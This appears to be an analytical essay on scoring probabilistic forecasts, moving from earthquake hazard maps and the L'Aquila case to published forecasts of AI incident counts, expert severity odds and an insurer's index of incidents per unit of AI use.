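Suppose the average model gives each of 100 widely separated sites a 10% chance of strong shaking, and the models' estimates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The expected number of sites with strong shaking is 10. If 18 sites have it, a forecaster who published only the 10% has probably failed, because the chance of 18 or more is 1%. Allowing for the disagreement between models raises that chance to about 5%. If 25 sites have it, the whole set of models has failed, because the chance of 25 or more is 0.2% even with this allowance.

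A single published figure doesn't show this disagreement. Marzocchi and Montanari (2026), who worked with a task force of Italian scientists and users of forecasts, point out that someone given a 15% chance cannot know whether the models agree or whether 15% is the average of widely different answers. For example, the next working group lowered the Bay Area figure to 62%, which USGS explains came from weighing several theories that gave anything from 37% to 87%. Given that range, the earlier margin of 10 points looks too narrow.

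ABC7 San Francisco (2026) reported that the estimate had risen again, from 72% to over 74% for the next few decades. According to The Inertia, it rose because no such earthquake had struck since the previous calculation in 2014, but that reasoning is disputed. Quiet years raise the probability if strain builds up on a fault until it breaks, but they change nothing in a Poisson process. Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017) argue in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?* that the longer it has been since the last earthquake, the longer the expected wait for the next, because earthquakes cluster and a long gap suggests a quiet spell. On that view, the gap since 2014 could lower the probability.

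Marzocchi and Jordan have answered the claim that earthquake probabilities can have no testable meaning. But their answer covers only collections of sites or periods, and someone has to judge which ones belong together. The Bay Area figure still can't be tested on its own. It implies a 30% chance of no large earthquake by 2030, so the absence of one wouldn't show that the figure was wrong. The figure is best read as a summary of what several models imply.

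### Hazard maps and the Tohoku earthquake

An earthquake hazard map shows the strength of shaking that each place has a stated chance of exceeding within a set period. The usual method, probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, goes back to a 1968 paper by the engineer Allin Cornell. The analyst estimates how often each fault or zone produces earthquakes of each size, calculates how strongly each earthquake would shake a given site, and adds up the probabilities. Many maps use a 10% chance in fifty years, which corresponds to an average of once in 475 years. American building codes generally use 2% in fifty years, or about once in 2,475 years.

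Stein, Geller and Liu (2012), in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, argued that these maps have failed in major disasters. Their main example is the Tohoku earthquake of 11 March 2011. Official forecasts had set a maximum magnitude of 8.0 for that stretch of the Japanese coast. The earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0, so its seismic moment was about 32 times that of a magnitude 8.0 earthquake. Stein and Friedrich (2014) add the 2010 Haiti earthquake, which killed more than 100,000 people and occurred on a fault that a 2001 map had marked as low hazard, and the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, which shook the ground much harder than had been forecast for the next 10,000 years. According to a comparison by Geller, reproduced in EARTH Magazine's *Assessing how well earthquake hazard maps work*, every earthquake in Japan since 1979 that killed ten or more people struck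 an area that the national map rated as low hazard.

Mulargia and colleagues want to abandon the method altogether. They argue that it confuses past frequencies with probabilities and conflicts with what seismologists know. Analysts commonly assume that earthquakes follow a Poisson process. Real earthquakes cluster too much for that, so analysts first delete the aftershocks from the catalogue. But aftershocks can be destructive, like the one that devastated Christchurch. Mulargia and colleagues suspect that the method survives because it protects everyone involved. Seismologists supply the rates, engineers run the calculation, and "a seemingly objective number pops out". If the building later falls down, each can say that they followed the accepted procedure.

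Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012), in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?*, reply that the critics have confused observations of where earthquakes occur with calculations of ground motion. A hazard map does not rule out a large earthquake in an area marked as low hazard. If the map gives each site a 10% chance of shaking above its mapped level in fifty years, about one site in ten should exceed that level in that time. A fair test has to include the sites that stayed below their mapped levels, because counting only those that exceeded them would make even a perfect map appear to fail.

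The Japanese comparison is better evidence than a list of disasters because it covers a whole country over a fixed period. How strong it is depends on how many deadly earthquakes the map implied for the high-hazard areas. If there were ten deadly earthquakes (an invented number) and the map implied that half would strike those areas, the chance that none did is about 1 in 1,000. If the map implied only a fifth, the chance is 11%. Death tolls also depend on how many people live nearby and how well their houses are built, which a hazard map does not show.

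Researchers have since compared maps with recorded shaking, and the results only partly support the critics. *Why Does Psha Overpredict Historically Observed Shaking Data?* (Salditch, 2023) reports that historical shaking was weaker than the maps implied in most of the regions studied so far. Longer records did not consistently improve the match. Part of the gap may come from the equations that convert older measures of shaking into the units on the maps, and part from averaging the models, since a few models with very strong shaking pull up the mean. The median tends to give a closer match. If maps usually overestimate shaking, Tohoku does not represent their typical error, though a map that is too high in most places can still be far too low where a major earthquake strikes.

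A study led by Edward Brooks, a graduate student at Northwestern University, compared Japan's official earthquake hazard map with two deliberately uninformative ones. One gave the whole country the same hazard, and the other shuffled the hazard levels at random. Both beat the official map by the most commonly used measure, according to innovations-report's *Babe Ruth and earthquake hazard maps*.

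A measure that only checks whether the right share of sites exceeded the mapped shaking can easily produce such a result. Imagine 100 sites, five of which should have shaking above the mapped level. The shaking exceeds the official map's level at eight sites scattered around the country, and the uniform map's level at exactly five, all beside the same active fault. The uniform map scores better, although it would not show a builder which places were dangerous. A measure of the gap between mapped and actual shaking at each site would be more informative.

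Hanks and colleagues' distinction cannot excuse the magnitude limit at Tohoku, which was an error in the forecast's inputs. If a coast has one earthquake of magnitude 8 or more per century, the Gutenberg–Richter law with b = 1 gives one of magnitude 9 or more about every thousand years. A ceiling of 8.0 sets the rate of these larger earthquakes to zero and leaves out the danger of a very large tsunami. The tsunami caused most of the deaths in 2011. Mulargia and colleagues are right that the largest earthquake in a short record is a poor upper limit.

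The critics are less convincing when they ask everyone to scrap the method, because officials still have to decide how strong a reactor building should be. They propose beginning with the weakest buildings, admitting the uncertainty and sharing responsibility for the decision, which would help but would not replace an estimate of how hard the ground may shake. The defenders, however, cannot claim that tests have vindicated the maps. Marzocchi and Montanari acknowledge that observations are often scarce, and that researchers often have to check a model against data they used to build it, a check that a flawed model can pass.

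Researchers also still disagree about where to look for evidence. Mulargia and colleagues criticised a 2012 study by Parsons and others of Japan's Nankai zone for treating the debate over characteristic earthquakes, which supposedly recur on the same fault at a similar size, as unresolved. They wrote that settling the debate might take hundreds of years of data from a single zone, but that ten years are enough if researchers pool data from all the world's subduction zones. *Comments on ‘Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?’* (2018) answers that the Nankai study had asked whether a reasonable hazard assessment was possible without the characteristic model. Pooled data, like global tests of forecasts, cannot show whether a model is right for the one zone a planner cares about.

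### Easy opponents

A forecast can look skilful because its author compared it with a poor alternative. Researchers usually test a set of predictions by calculating how many would have succeeded by luck if earthquakes followed some random model. When the actual number is much higher, they tend to conclude that the predictions have merit. Luen and Stark (2008) explain in *Testing earthquake predictions* that the random model may instead be a bad description of earthquakes, for instance because it leaves out clustering.

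A predictor can appear to have skill just by raising alarms after earthquakes, when more are likely anyway. Suppose that 100 earthquakes occur and that a predictor's alarms cover 5% of the area and time. If earthquakes struck at random, about five would fall within the alarms, and there would be almost no chance of 40 doing so. But 40 could fall within them if the predictor raised the alarms after earlier earthquakes.

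Luen and Stark therefore recommend taking the actual earthquakes as given and comparing the predictions with a simple rule. One such rule raises an alarm after every earthquake above a certain magnitude, covering a fixed distance around it for a fixed number of days. If the rule's alarms also cover 5% of the area and time and catch 45 of the 100 earthquakes, the predictor has added nothing. Kagan used this kind of rule to judge predictions by a Greek group called VAN. Stark compared the same predictions with a version of the rule in which a biased coin decides whether each earthquake sets off an alarm.

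Many studies that use neural networks to forecast earthquakes compare them with weak baselines or none. *Nature* published a network with 13,000 parameters for forecasting where aftershocks would strike, and other researchers later reproduced its result with a single-layer network. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) cites a survey of 77 articles from 1994 to 2019, of which only 47% compared their networks with any baseline. Of the articles that did, 78% used other machine-learning methods with the same data. The 2025 review puts the share with a baseline at 66.9%, but most of those baselines were other machine-learning methods or a simple Poisson model.

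In *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, a neural network beat a linear model at forecasting weekly earthquake counts in Central Asia. The advantage disappeared once the researchers gave the linear model a separate constant for each map cell, to account for some places being more active than others. The network had apparently done better because it had learned where earthquakes usually happen.

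Luen and Stark's criticism also applies to some of the Californian test results. The daily models made their largest gains over a fixed map, which could not change after an earthquake. An automatic alarm would probably have beaten that map too. Those gains mainly confirm that earthquakes cluster and that forecasts should use this clustering.

Stark says that the simple rule predicts earthquakes "quite well" and considers the random models unnecessary. But the rule only turns an alarm on or off, so a hospital cannot use it to estimate whether to expect two more damaging shocks or twenty. ETAS gives an expected number, and in the Californian tests most such models got the total roughly right. Marzocchi and Montanari call such agreement with observations reliability and distinguish it from skill, which means doing better than rival forecasts.

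The point about baselines still holds after this reply, and the better benchmarks now include a strong baseline. Stockman and colleagues built their benchmark partly because an earlier one had no comparison with ETAS. By the same standard, a new model of AI incidents should have to predict better than last year's rate adjusted for growth in use, not just better than the assumption that every month is alike.

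### L'Aquila and the use of small probabilities

In early 2009 a swarm of small earthquakes unsettled residents of the Italian city of L'Aquila. A local technician was warning of a large earthquake based on radon gas measurements. On 31 March, the day after a shock of about magnitude 4.1, a government commission on major risks met in the city. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that the situation was favourable because the small shocks were continually discharging energy. On 6 April an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed more than 300 people.

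Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers who had taken part in the meeting with manslaughter. They accused the seven of assessing the risk superficially and giving the public incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information, not of failing to predict the earthquake. Prosecutors said this had persuaded some victims to stay indoors that night instead of following the local custom of sleeping outside after a shock. In October 2012 a court found all seven guilty over 29 of the deaths and sentenced each to six years in prison, the punishment named in the title of Cooke's (2024) chapter on the case in *Numbers*. An appeal court acquitted the six experts in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld that outcome in 2015.

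It was wrong to reassure people that small earthquakes made a large one less likely by releasing energy. One earthquake of magnitude 6.3 has the seismic moment of about 2,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4.1, so a swarm of small ones cannot release most of the energy stored in a fault. Small earthquakes in fact make a large one more likely. The open questions are how much more likely, and whether knowing this would have helped anyone.

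USGS's figure for earthquakes worldwide, a 5% chance that a larger one follows nearby within a week, allows a rough estimate. At b = 1, the chance that a magnitude 4.1 leads to a 6.3 or more is

0.05 × 10^(−2.2) ≈ 0.03%

or about 1 in 3,200. If such an earthquake normally strikes near the city once in 300 years, the chance in an ordinary week is about 1 in 16,000. The shock of 30 March had therefore raised the danger about fivefold, and it was still very small. The rest of the swarm would have raised it further, but even at ten times the estimate, an order to evacuate would have been a false alarm more than 99 times out of 100. Critics of short-term forecasting ask what a mayor is supposed to do with a number like that.

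Marzocchi and Montanari would answer that scientists should supply the probability and decision-makers should set the threshold for acting on it. The threshold depends on what the action costs. Suppose evacuating 70,000 people for a week costs €500 each, or €35 million, and would save 300 lives if an earthquake struck. If the government values each life at €5 million, or €1,500 million in total, evacuation is worth its cost when the probability exceeds 35/1,500, or 2.3%, which is about seventy times the estimate.

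Cheaper measures are worth taking at lower probabilities. A resident of an old stone house who would have a 5% chance of dying in such an earthquake faces a risk of about 1 in 64,000 for the week. At the same value per life, avoiding that risk is worth about €11 a night. A hotel costs more than that, but a spare bed in a relative's sturdier house may not. People who slept outside after a shock were making a similarly reasonable choice, and an official who called the situation favourable gave them a reason to stop.

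Stark would not accept this arithmetic, because he doubts that anyone can measure lives and money in the same units, and he notes that people facing a single choice often do not want to maximise an average. He would instead start from a budget and ask, for example, how a city with $10 million to strengthen a building could best spend it. This is good advice for permanent measures, since a fragile school needs work whatever next week's earthquake probability is, but it does not help a resident decide where to sleep tonight.

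Critics are right that forecasts like the one for L'Aquila can rarely justify evacuating a city. Such forecasts can support modest precautions, provided that officials report both the increase in risk and the low absolute chance. People told only that the risk is five times the usual level might flee, while those told only that the chance is one in 3,200 might ignore it.

### Geller's case against prediction

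Robert Geller, a seismologist at the University of Tokyo, has argued since the 1990s that earthquakes cannot be predicted. He and his co-authors define a prediction as an alarm accurate and reliable enough to justify measures such as evacuation. Mulargia and colleagues write that researchers have looked for a basis for such alarms for about 130 years without success. To calculate when a fault will fail, a seismologist would need to know the past stress, the rock properties and the fluid flow at every point in the crust, which is practically impossible. Earlier seismic activity does not help either, because it shows no correlation with an earthquake's magnitude, and a fault may look the same before a magnitude 8 earthquake as before a magnitude 4.

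Forecasters can accept all of this, and ETAS already draws every magnitude at random. Forecasting the worldwide yearly count doesn't require knowing the state of any fault. If earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more follow a Poisson process with a worldwide average of 17 a year, there will be between 10 and 24 of them in more than nine years out of ten.

Geller and his co-authors sometimes blur the difference. Mulargia and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Parsons and others as an example of failed prediction, saying it argued that a great earthquake in Istanbul was imminent. Parsons and others had estimated a 62% chance of strong shaking in the city within thirty years. At a constant rate, such a forecast leaves a 58% chance of no strong shaking in the first seventeen years, so the lack of an earthquake by 2017 was no evidence against it.

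Their further claim, that no existing method gives reliable estimates of seismic hazard, does concern rates. But it needs evidence from the forecasts' track record, and doesn't follow from the impossibility of predicting single earthquakes. Marzocchi and Jordan similarly reply to pessimists in general that severe tests can separate predictable behaviour from unpredictable behaviour. So far, the number of moderate earthquakes in California over a decade has proved fairly predictable, unlike the size of the next earthquake.

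Geller's argument gives reason to doubt that better rate forecasts will gradually turn into predictions. Two decades after Ogata proposed ETAS, forecasters in the Californian tests still could not predict when a major earthquake sequence would begin.

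## Forecasts of AI incidents made so far

Few people have published forecasts of AI incidents, and they did not all forecast the same thing. A hackathon team forecast the yearly number of incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID). A panel of experts gave odds on how severe the harm from AI will be by 2030. A group of insurers and researchers estimated how the number of incidents per unit of use has changed, and argued that the worst losses are growing. Only the hackathon team gave yearly figures that can already be compared with later counts.

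### A model of the yearly count

In November 2025 a team at a hackathon on AI forecasting predicted that AIID's yearly count would be six to eleven times as high by 2030. Its model is a Poisson regression, which lets the expected count change from year to year. Leaving out some refinements, it has the form

log(expected incidents in year t) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − 2021)

The last term in the model is zero until 2021 and then makes the growth steeper, because recorded incidents began to rise faster around that year. The team gave recent years more weight and checked the Poisson distribution against a negative binomial one. A second model divided each year's total among seven areas of risk. The median forecasts rise from 302 incidents in 2025 to 438 in 2026 and 1,902 in 2030, growth of about 44% a year. The team also adjusted the results so that the model cannot forecast a decline in the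 totals.

The team back-tested the model by fitting it to earlier years and forecasting the next one. The baseline was the average of the previous three years multiplied by recent growth.

| Year | Model | Baseline | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | Off by about 3 | 98 |
| 2023 | 120 | 128 | 149 |
| 2024 | 204 | 160 | 215 |

The model's average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for the baseline, but the baseline was closer in two of the three years. The baseline is also weak because, when counts are growing, a three-year average is about two years out of date, and one year of growth only brings it up to last year's level. A better simple rule is to assume that last year's growth will repeat. For 2024, this rule gives 227 incidents, an error of 12, compared with 11 for the model.

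The model's 90% intervals are less reliable than they look. All three recorded counts fell inside them, but the team had widened the intervals until they did. On average, the widened intervals were 1.68 times as wide as the count, or about 340 incidents wide for a count of 200. The interval for 2030, from about 1,250 to 2,500, is only 0.66 times as wide as its median, even though a forecast five years ahead should be less certain than one for next year.

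The team also mislabeled the baseline in its headline. It divided the ends of the 2030 interval by 215 and called that the figure for 2025, but 215 is its count for 2024. The increase from its own 2025 forecast is four- to eightfold.

### Scoring 2025 and 2026

The forecast of 302 incidents for 2025 was too low. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* gives an early count of 346. In April 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, put the count at 362, compared with 233 for 2024. Atherton's list of entries the editors added from May to July 2026 includes at least 37 dated 2025, which would bring that year's total to about 400. The forecast was 13% below the first count, 17% below the second and about 25% below the estimated total.

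Part of the gap arises because the team counted 215 incidents in 2024, while Stanford HAI reports 233. Scaling the forecast up to match gives 327, which is 10% below 362. However, the team's forecast for 2025 used incidents already recorded that year, an advantage its back-tests did not have. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that the count for 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October. Simply repeating the previous year's growth in the team's own counts gives 310, without any data from 2025.

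A plain Poisson model with an expected count of 302 would have failed, because it gives only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of a count of 362 or more.

The forecasts for each type of risk were less accurate than the forecast for the total. The team forecast that misinformation incidents would rise from 40 to 64 in 2025 and discrimination and toxicity incidents from 26 to 37, but Booth reports that misinformation and discrimination incidents both declined. The team also forecast that malicious use would fall slightly, from 83 incidents to 76. However, MIT finds that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and because the total also rose, the number of these incidents increased. The team correctly forecast a rise in incidents involving problems between people and AI, such as harmful dependence on chatbots. Incidents entered late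 may have changed some of these comparisons since January.

It is too early to score forecasts for 2026, but the year's total can be roughly estimated from AIID's incident numbers, which editors assign in the order they enter incidents. The numbers went from 1362 at the beginning of February to 1828 in mid-November, or 467 entries. Of the 122 entries from 1471 to 1592, 72 are dated 2026, 37 are dated 2025, 10 are dated earlier and 3 have no date. If about 60% of all 467 belong to 2026, the year had around 280 incidents by mid-November, plus a few entered in January. At the recent pace, it would end with about 350, and entries made in 2027 could add another 50 or more.

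The forecast of 438 may therefore be only slightly too high. But the model reached it by starting too low in 2025 and then adding 45%. If the final counts are about 400 for both years, the count hardly grew, yet the forecast for 2030 depends on growth of about 44% every year.

Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) warns that AIID keeps revising its counts for past years. A forecaster should therefore state in advance the date on which the count will be read, such as 30 June of the following year.

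### Why a correct count may say little about harm

Two entries that AIID displayed in November 2026 each add one to the incident count, although they differ greatly in harm. In one, a self-driving bus hit a roadside wall in Toyooka, Japan, and nobody was hurt. In the other, a Taiwanese gang allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least $28 million.

The count also depends on how much the editors search for incidents. AIID added 101 entries from August to October 2025, 108 from November to January, 109 from February to April 2026, 148 from May to July and 210 from August to mid-November. Atherton's searches of the Balkan press added some incidents from as far back as 2023. He also told Booth that the growth in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

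The hackathon team says that one person compiled half of the reports in the database. The editors would need to enter about 160 incidents a month to record 1,902 in 2030, up from about 60 a month in the autumn of 2026. The forecast could turn out wrong because they run out of time, or right because they automate the work, regardless of how the number of harmful incidents changes.

Another database would give quite different numbers. According to Stanford HAI, the OECD's automated monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, almost as many as the team forecast for AIID in the whole year.

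These limits matter because the team recommended that policymakers prioritize malicious use, misinformation and system failures, where it expected the largest increases. To set those priorities, policymakers would need to know how much harm a typical incident of each kind does, since a thousand fake celebrity advertisements may do less harm than one wrongly trusted medical device.

### Experts' odds on severity

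MIT FutureTech ran a Delphi study of 24 AI risks. In a Delphi study, experts can normally revise their answers after seeing those of the group. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was to occur between 2025 and 2030. The experts did this for one scenario in which governments and organisations carry on as before, with no new measures against AI risks, and another in which they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The published chart shows the average number of points for each risk and level.

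This has the form of a forecast, because it assigns probabilities to severity levels over a stated period, but the wording doesn't specify what has to happen for a level to count. Over five years, fraud will certainly cause some negligible losses and some larger ones, so several levels will occur, yet the 100 points are divided among the levels as if only one could. An expert might have been thinking of the worst single event, the total harm over five years or the severity of a typical incident.

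An expert's answers could differ widely depending on whether the question is about a typical incident or the worst one. Suppose an expert expects 1,000 incidents, of which 900 are negligible, 99 are minor and one is substantial. For a typical incident, the expert should give the substantial level 0.1 points. For the worst incident, the expert should give it 63 points if incidents follow a Poisson process, because the chance of at least one substantial incident is then 63%. The experts were told to use the highest level if a risk could cause several types of harm, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that the question was about the worst incident.

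Averaging also hides disagreement. If nine experts give a catastrophe no points and one gives it 50, the average is 5, which none of them believes. Whole points are a coarse measure for very rare events. One point means a 1% chance in five years, or about one event in 500 years. If experts gave one point to a catastrophe from each of the 24 risks, mainly to avoid writing zero, their answers would imply a 21% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, assuming the risks are independent.

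#### What could show the experts wrong?

The experts' probabilities can be tested across all 24 risks together, although no outcome for a single risk can refute a probability of 20%. Suppose, for illustration, that the average expert gave 20 points to the top two levels for every risk. About five of the 24 risks should then reach one of those levels by the end of 2030. If the risks were independent, there would be a 0.5% chance that none did and a 1.3% chance that ten or more did. Either result would be strong evidence against the experts' forecasts.

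However, AI risks are probably not independent. A single very capable model, available to anyone, could make fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation worse at the same time. In the extreme case where all the risks rise together, the chance that none reaches the top two levels is 80%, so that outcome would not show whether the forecasts were right. The forecasts can be scored as a set only if the experts also estimate how closely the risks are linked.

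The test also requires an agreed record of incidents and their severity. The AI Incident Tracker can list incidents above a chosen severity for each area of risk. But in the pilot study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, human reviewers agreed only weakly about severity. Each language model classified the same incidents three times, and the most consistent model gave the same answer 94% of the time, while the least consistent did so 69% of the time. The tracker also would not show a gradual global loss of privacy, which is one of the catastrophes on the experts' scale.

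Someone must also decide which scenario came true. If governments pass new laws and the harm is small, an expert who expected disaster can say that the laws prevented it. Before 2030, MIT FutureTech could publish a rule that specifies which record to use, who does the rating, and which measures count as a change of course. That would make the forecast testable, at least for risks that cause visible incidents.

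### Incidents per unit of use

Neither forecast accounts for how much people use AI. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure AI incidents relative to use, much as road deaths are measured per mile driven. They combined several data series into an index of incidents and several more into an index of usage, and set both to 1 in 2023.

The incident index has four parts:

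- AIID incidents that involve generative AI;
- OpenAI's figures on content it moderated, notices it received under EU rules and reports it made to an American child protection centre;
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and reports to the same centre;
- lawsuits over generative AI, of which 173 date from 2023 to 2025.

The usage index combines the number of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and companies' spending on access to models. The spending counts double to balance the consumer figures.

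| | 2023 | 2025 | Range for 2025 with any one series left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1 | 3.77 | 2.54 to 5.94 |
| Usage | 1 | 19.26 | 15.13 to 33.58 |
| Incidents per unit of use | 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 to 0.31 |

Incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and usage by roughly 350%, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80% in two years. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two series each time, and it fell in 44 cases. They stress that three yearly values are too few to establish a trend.

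The published figures are inconsistent with the index being a simple average. Four series that average 3.77 add up to about 15.1, but the three that remain without the AIID series average 5.94 and add up to 17.8, so AIID's contribution would have to be negative. This is probably because much of the company data is missing or zero for 2023, which leaves no proper starting point for measuring growth in those series. Leaving out both AIID and the lawsuits raises the incident index to 145.8, the only case in which the ratio rose.

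Figures for 2023 do exist for AIID incidents, which roughly doubled by 2025, and for lawsuits, which roughly tripled. An index made from these two alone would have grown to about 2.6, and the ratio would have fallen by 86%. The ratio therefore falls either way, though the exact percentage means little.

It is harder to say whether AI became safer. Leaving out one series at a time cannot reveal a bias that affects them all. Trout and colleagues suspect that AIID misses a growing share of incidents as AI failures become routine. For that to explain the whole decline, the recorded share would have had to fall by four fifths in two years, which is conceivable for invented citations but not for deaths. The usage index may also exaggerate growth. Newer models process far more text to answer the same question, and Google now runs AI on ordinary searches. (The OECD notes that incidents have fallen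 as a share of all AI news, but news coverage is not a measure of use either.)

The only comparison within one company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the figures per message fell by only about 12%. The actual improvement could be larger if OpenAI detected a greater share of violations in 2025. The moderation figures also include harm that OpenAI prevented, so they aren't equivalent to a count of injuries or losses.

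Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and produced the analysis. Both findings suit the company, because a falling incident rate makes AI look insurable and growth in the worst losses makes insurance look necessary. Trout and colleagues do disclose the index's weaknesses in detail, including several that count against their conclusion.

The two trends matter more to a forecaster than the exact figures because they have opposite effects on the number of incidents. The ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 56% a year while usage multiplied by about 4.4, so incidents nearly doubled each year. Incidents would fall by 12% next year if usage only doubled and the ratio kept falling at the same pace, but would more than quadruple if usage kept growing at the same pace and the ratio stopped falling. The hackathon model extends only the net result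 of both trends, so its forecast would be the same in either case.

### Are the worst losses growing?

Trout and colleagues also argue that the most severe incidents are becoming more severe. In their account, the typical story of 2022 was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company in Minnesota was suing Google over false claims in Google's AI search results, which had allegedly cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. They expect that lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

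But the largest of many losses tends to be larger than the largest of a few, even if the risk in each incident stays the same. Suppose losses follow a power law with exponent s above a smallest loss x₀. Among n incidents, the expected number of losses of at least x is then

n × (x/x₀)^(−s)

The typical largest loss is roughly the size at which this number equals one:

largest loss ≈ x₀ × n^(1/s)

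The table shows how much the largest loss grows when only the number of incidents changes.

| Exponent s | Twice as many incidents | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (as for data breaches) | 2.7 times as large | 7.2 | 19.5 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 1.4 (as for deaths from terrorism) | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.4 |

The incident index grew by a factor of 3.77 from 2023 to 2025. With an exponent of 0.7, this growth alone would make the largest loss about 6.7 times as large.

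The same point holds without assuming a power law. If every incident has the same chance of being the worst, a year's chance of containing the record equals its share of the incidents. The hackathon team counted incidents for 2022 and 2023, and Stanford HAI counted them for 2024 and 2025. By these counts, 2025 had 43% of the incidents in those four years, so a record loss in 2025 would be unremarkable.

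The upward trend also depends on the choice of examples, because it appears only among chatbots and other recent systems, which companies had barely begun to use in 2022. Zillow and General Motors each reported losses of several hundred million dollars from older kinds of AI, and those losses occurred before 2025.

A better test would compare the share of incidents above a fixed loss, such as $1 million, from year to year. If the distribution of losses has not changed, that share should stay the same as the count grows. Detecting a change would take many large losses. If the number of incidents doubled from one year to the next and the number above $1 million rose from 5 to 20, chance alone would still produce a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time.

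There are other reasons to expect larger losses per incident. Trout and colleagues cite experiments in which models' capabilities improved faster than their reliability, and companies now let AI agents move money and change software. An agent that can delete a production database can do more damage than a chatbot that can only answer questions about it. Larger losses per incident would change the distribution of severity, but growth in use could also produce ever larger lawsuits, so we can't tell from a list of them whether the distribution has changed.

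An insurer needs more capital when its largest loss grows, even if the loss grows only because customers use AI more. In that case, however, the insurer can charge by usage and does not have to conclude that each use has become more dangerous.

### Do the data go out of date too fast?

Trout and colleagues doubt that insurers can rely on past losses at all. They write that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete without help doubles about every four months. At that rate, the oldest losses in a year of data would come from agents that could handle tasks only an eighth as long as current agents can. Customers are using different systems for different work by the time an actuary has collected enough claims to fit a model.

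Forecasting over short periods and refitting the model often, as seismologists do for aftershocks, works fairly well for common incidents. Suppose incidents average 30 a month and grow by 55% a year, as AIID's count did in 2025. A forecast for next month based on the average of the last twelve months would be about 21% too low, because the average is out of date. Using only the last three months reduces that error to 7%. The smaller sample raises the error due to chance from about 5% to 11%, but the total error still falls. Adding a growth term to the model would remove most of the remaining underestimate. Reporting delays limit this approach, but less for deepfakes, which usually reach AIID within days, than for self-driving cars.

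Frequent refitting does not work for severe incidents. If losses above $10 million occur five times a year, three months of data contain only one or two of them, and a model refitted that often would mostly fit noise. A forecaster needs several years of such losses to estimate their rate, but the technology changes over that time. This problem is therefore worst for the events that insurers and governments worry about most.

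Task length is also an imperfect measure of how fast the danger changes. An agent that can work alone for a day instead of an hour may cause more damage before anyone notices, or may make fewer mistakes per hour. Nobody has shown that losses, like task length, double every four months.

Insurers also usually fix a policy's price for a year, which limits the use of a weekly forecast. Trout and colleagues suggest tracking customers' use during the policy, much as some car insurers track driving, and testing each system before and after the sale, with test results substituting for claims data. They cite the precedent of nuclear power, where they say insurers with very little loss experience were rating accidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, probably thanks in part to inspections by their own engineers. This is encouraging about inspections, but less so about whether insurers can learn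 fast enough. The same report estimates that the cycle of development, use and learning takes about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for AI agents.

For the very largest losses, insurers usually use catastrophe models, which simulate rare events and estimate what each would cost. Such models exist for hurricanes, earthquakes and cyberattacks. Trout and colleagues urge modelling firms to start building them for AI, with estimates of the loss a company should expect to exceed once in 100 or 250 years.

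Three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of business use, so a fault at one of them could spread to thousands of customers. If insurers knew which customers depended on which provider, they could calculate the cost of such a fault fairly well, but not how often one would occur. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically collects data on these dependencies. For now, insurers exclude large failures of AI providers from their policies and cap payouts in the tens of millions of dollars.
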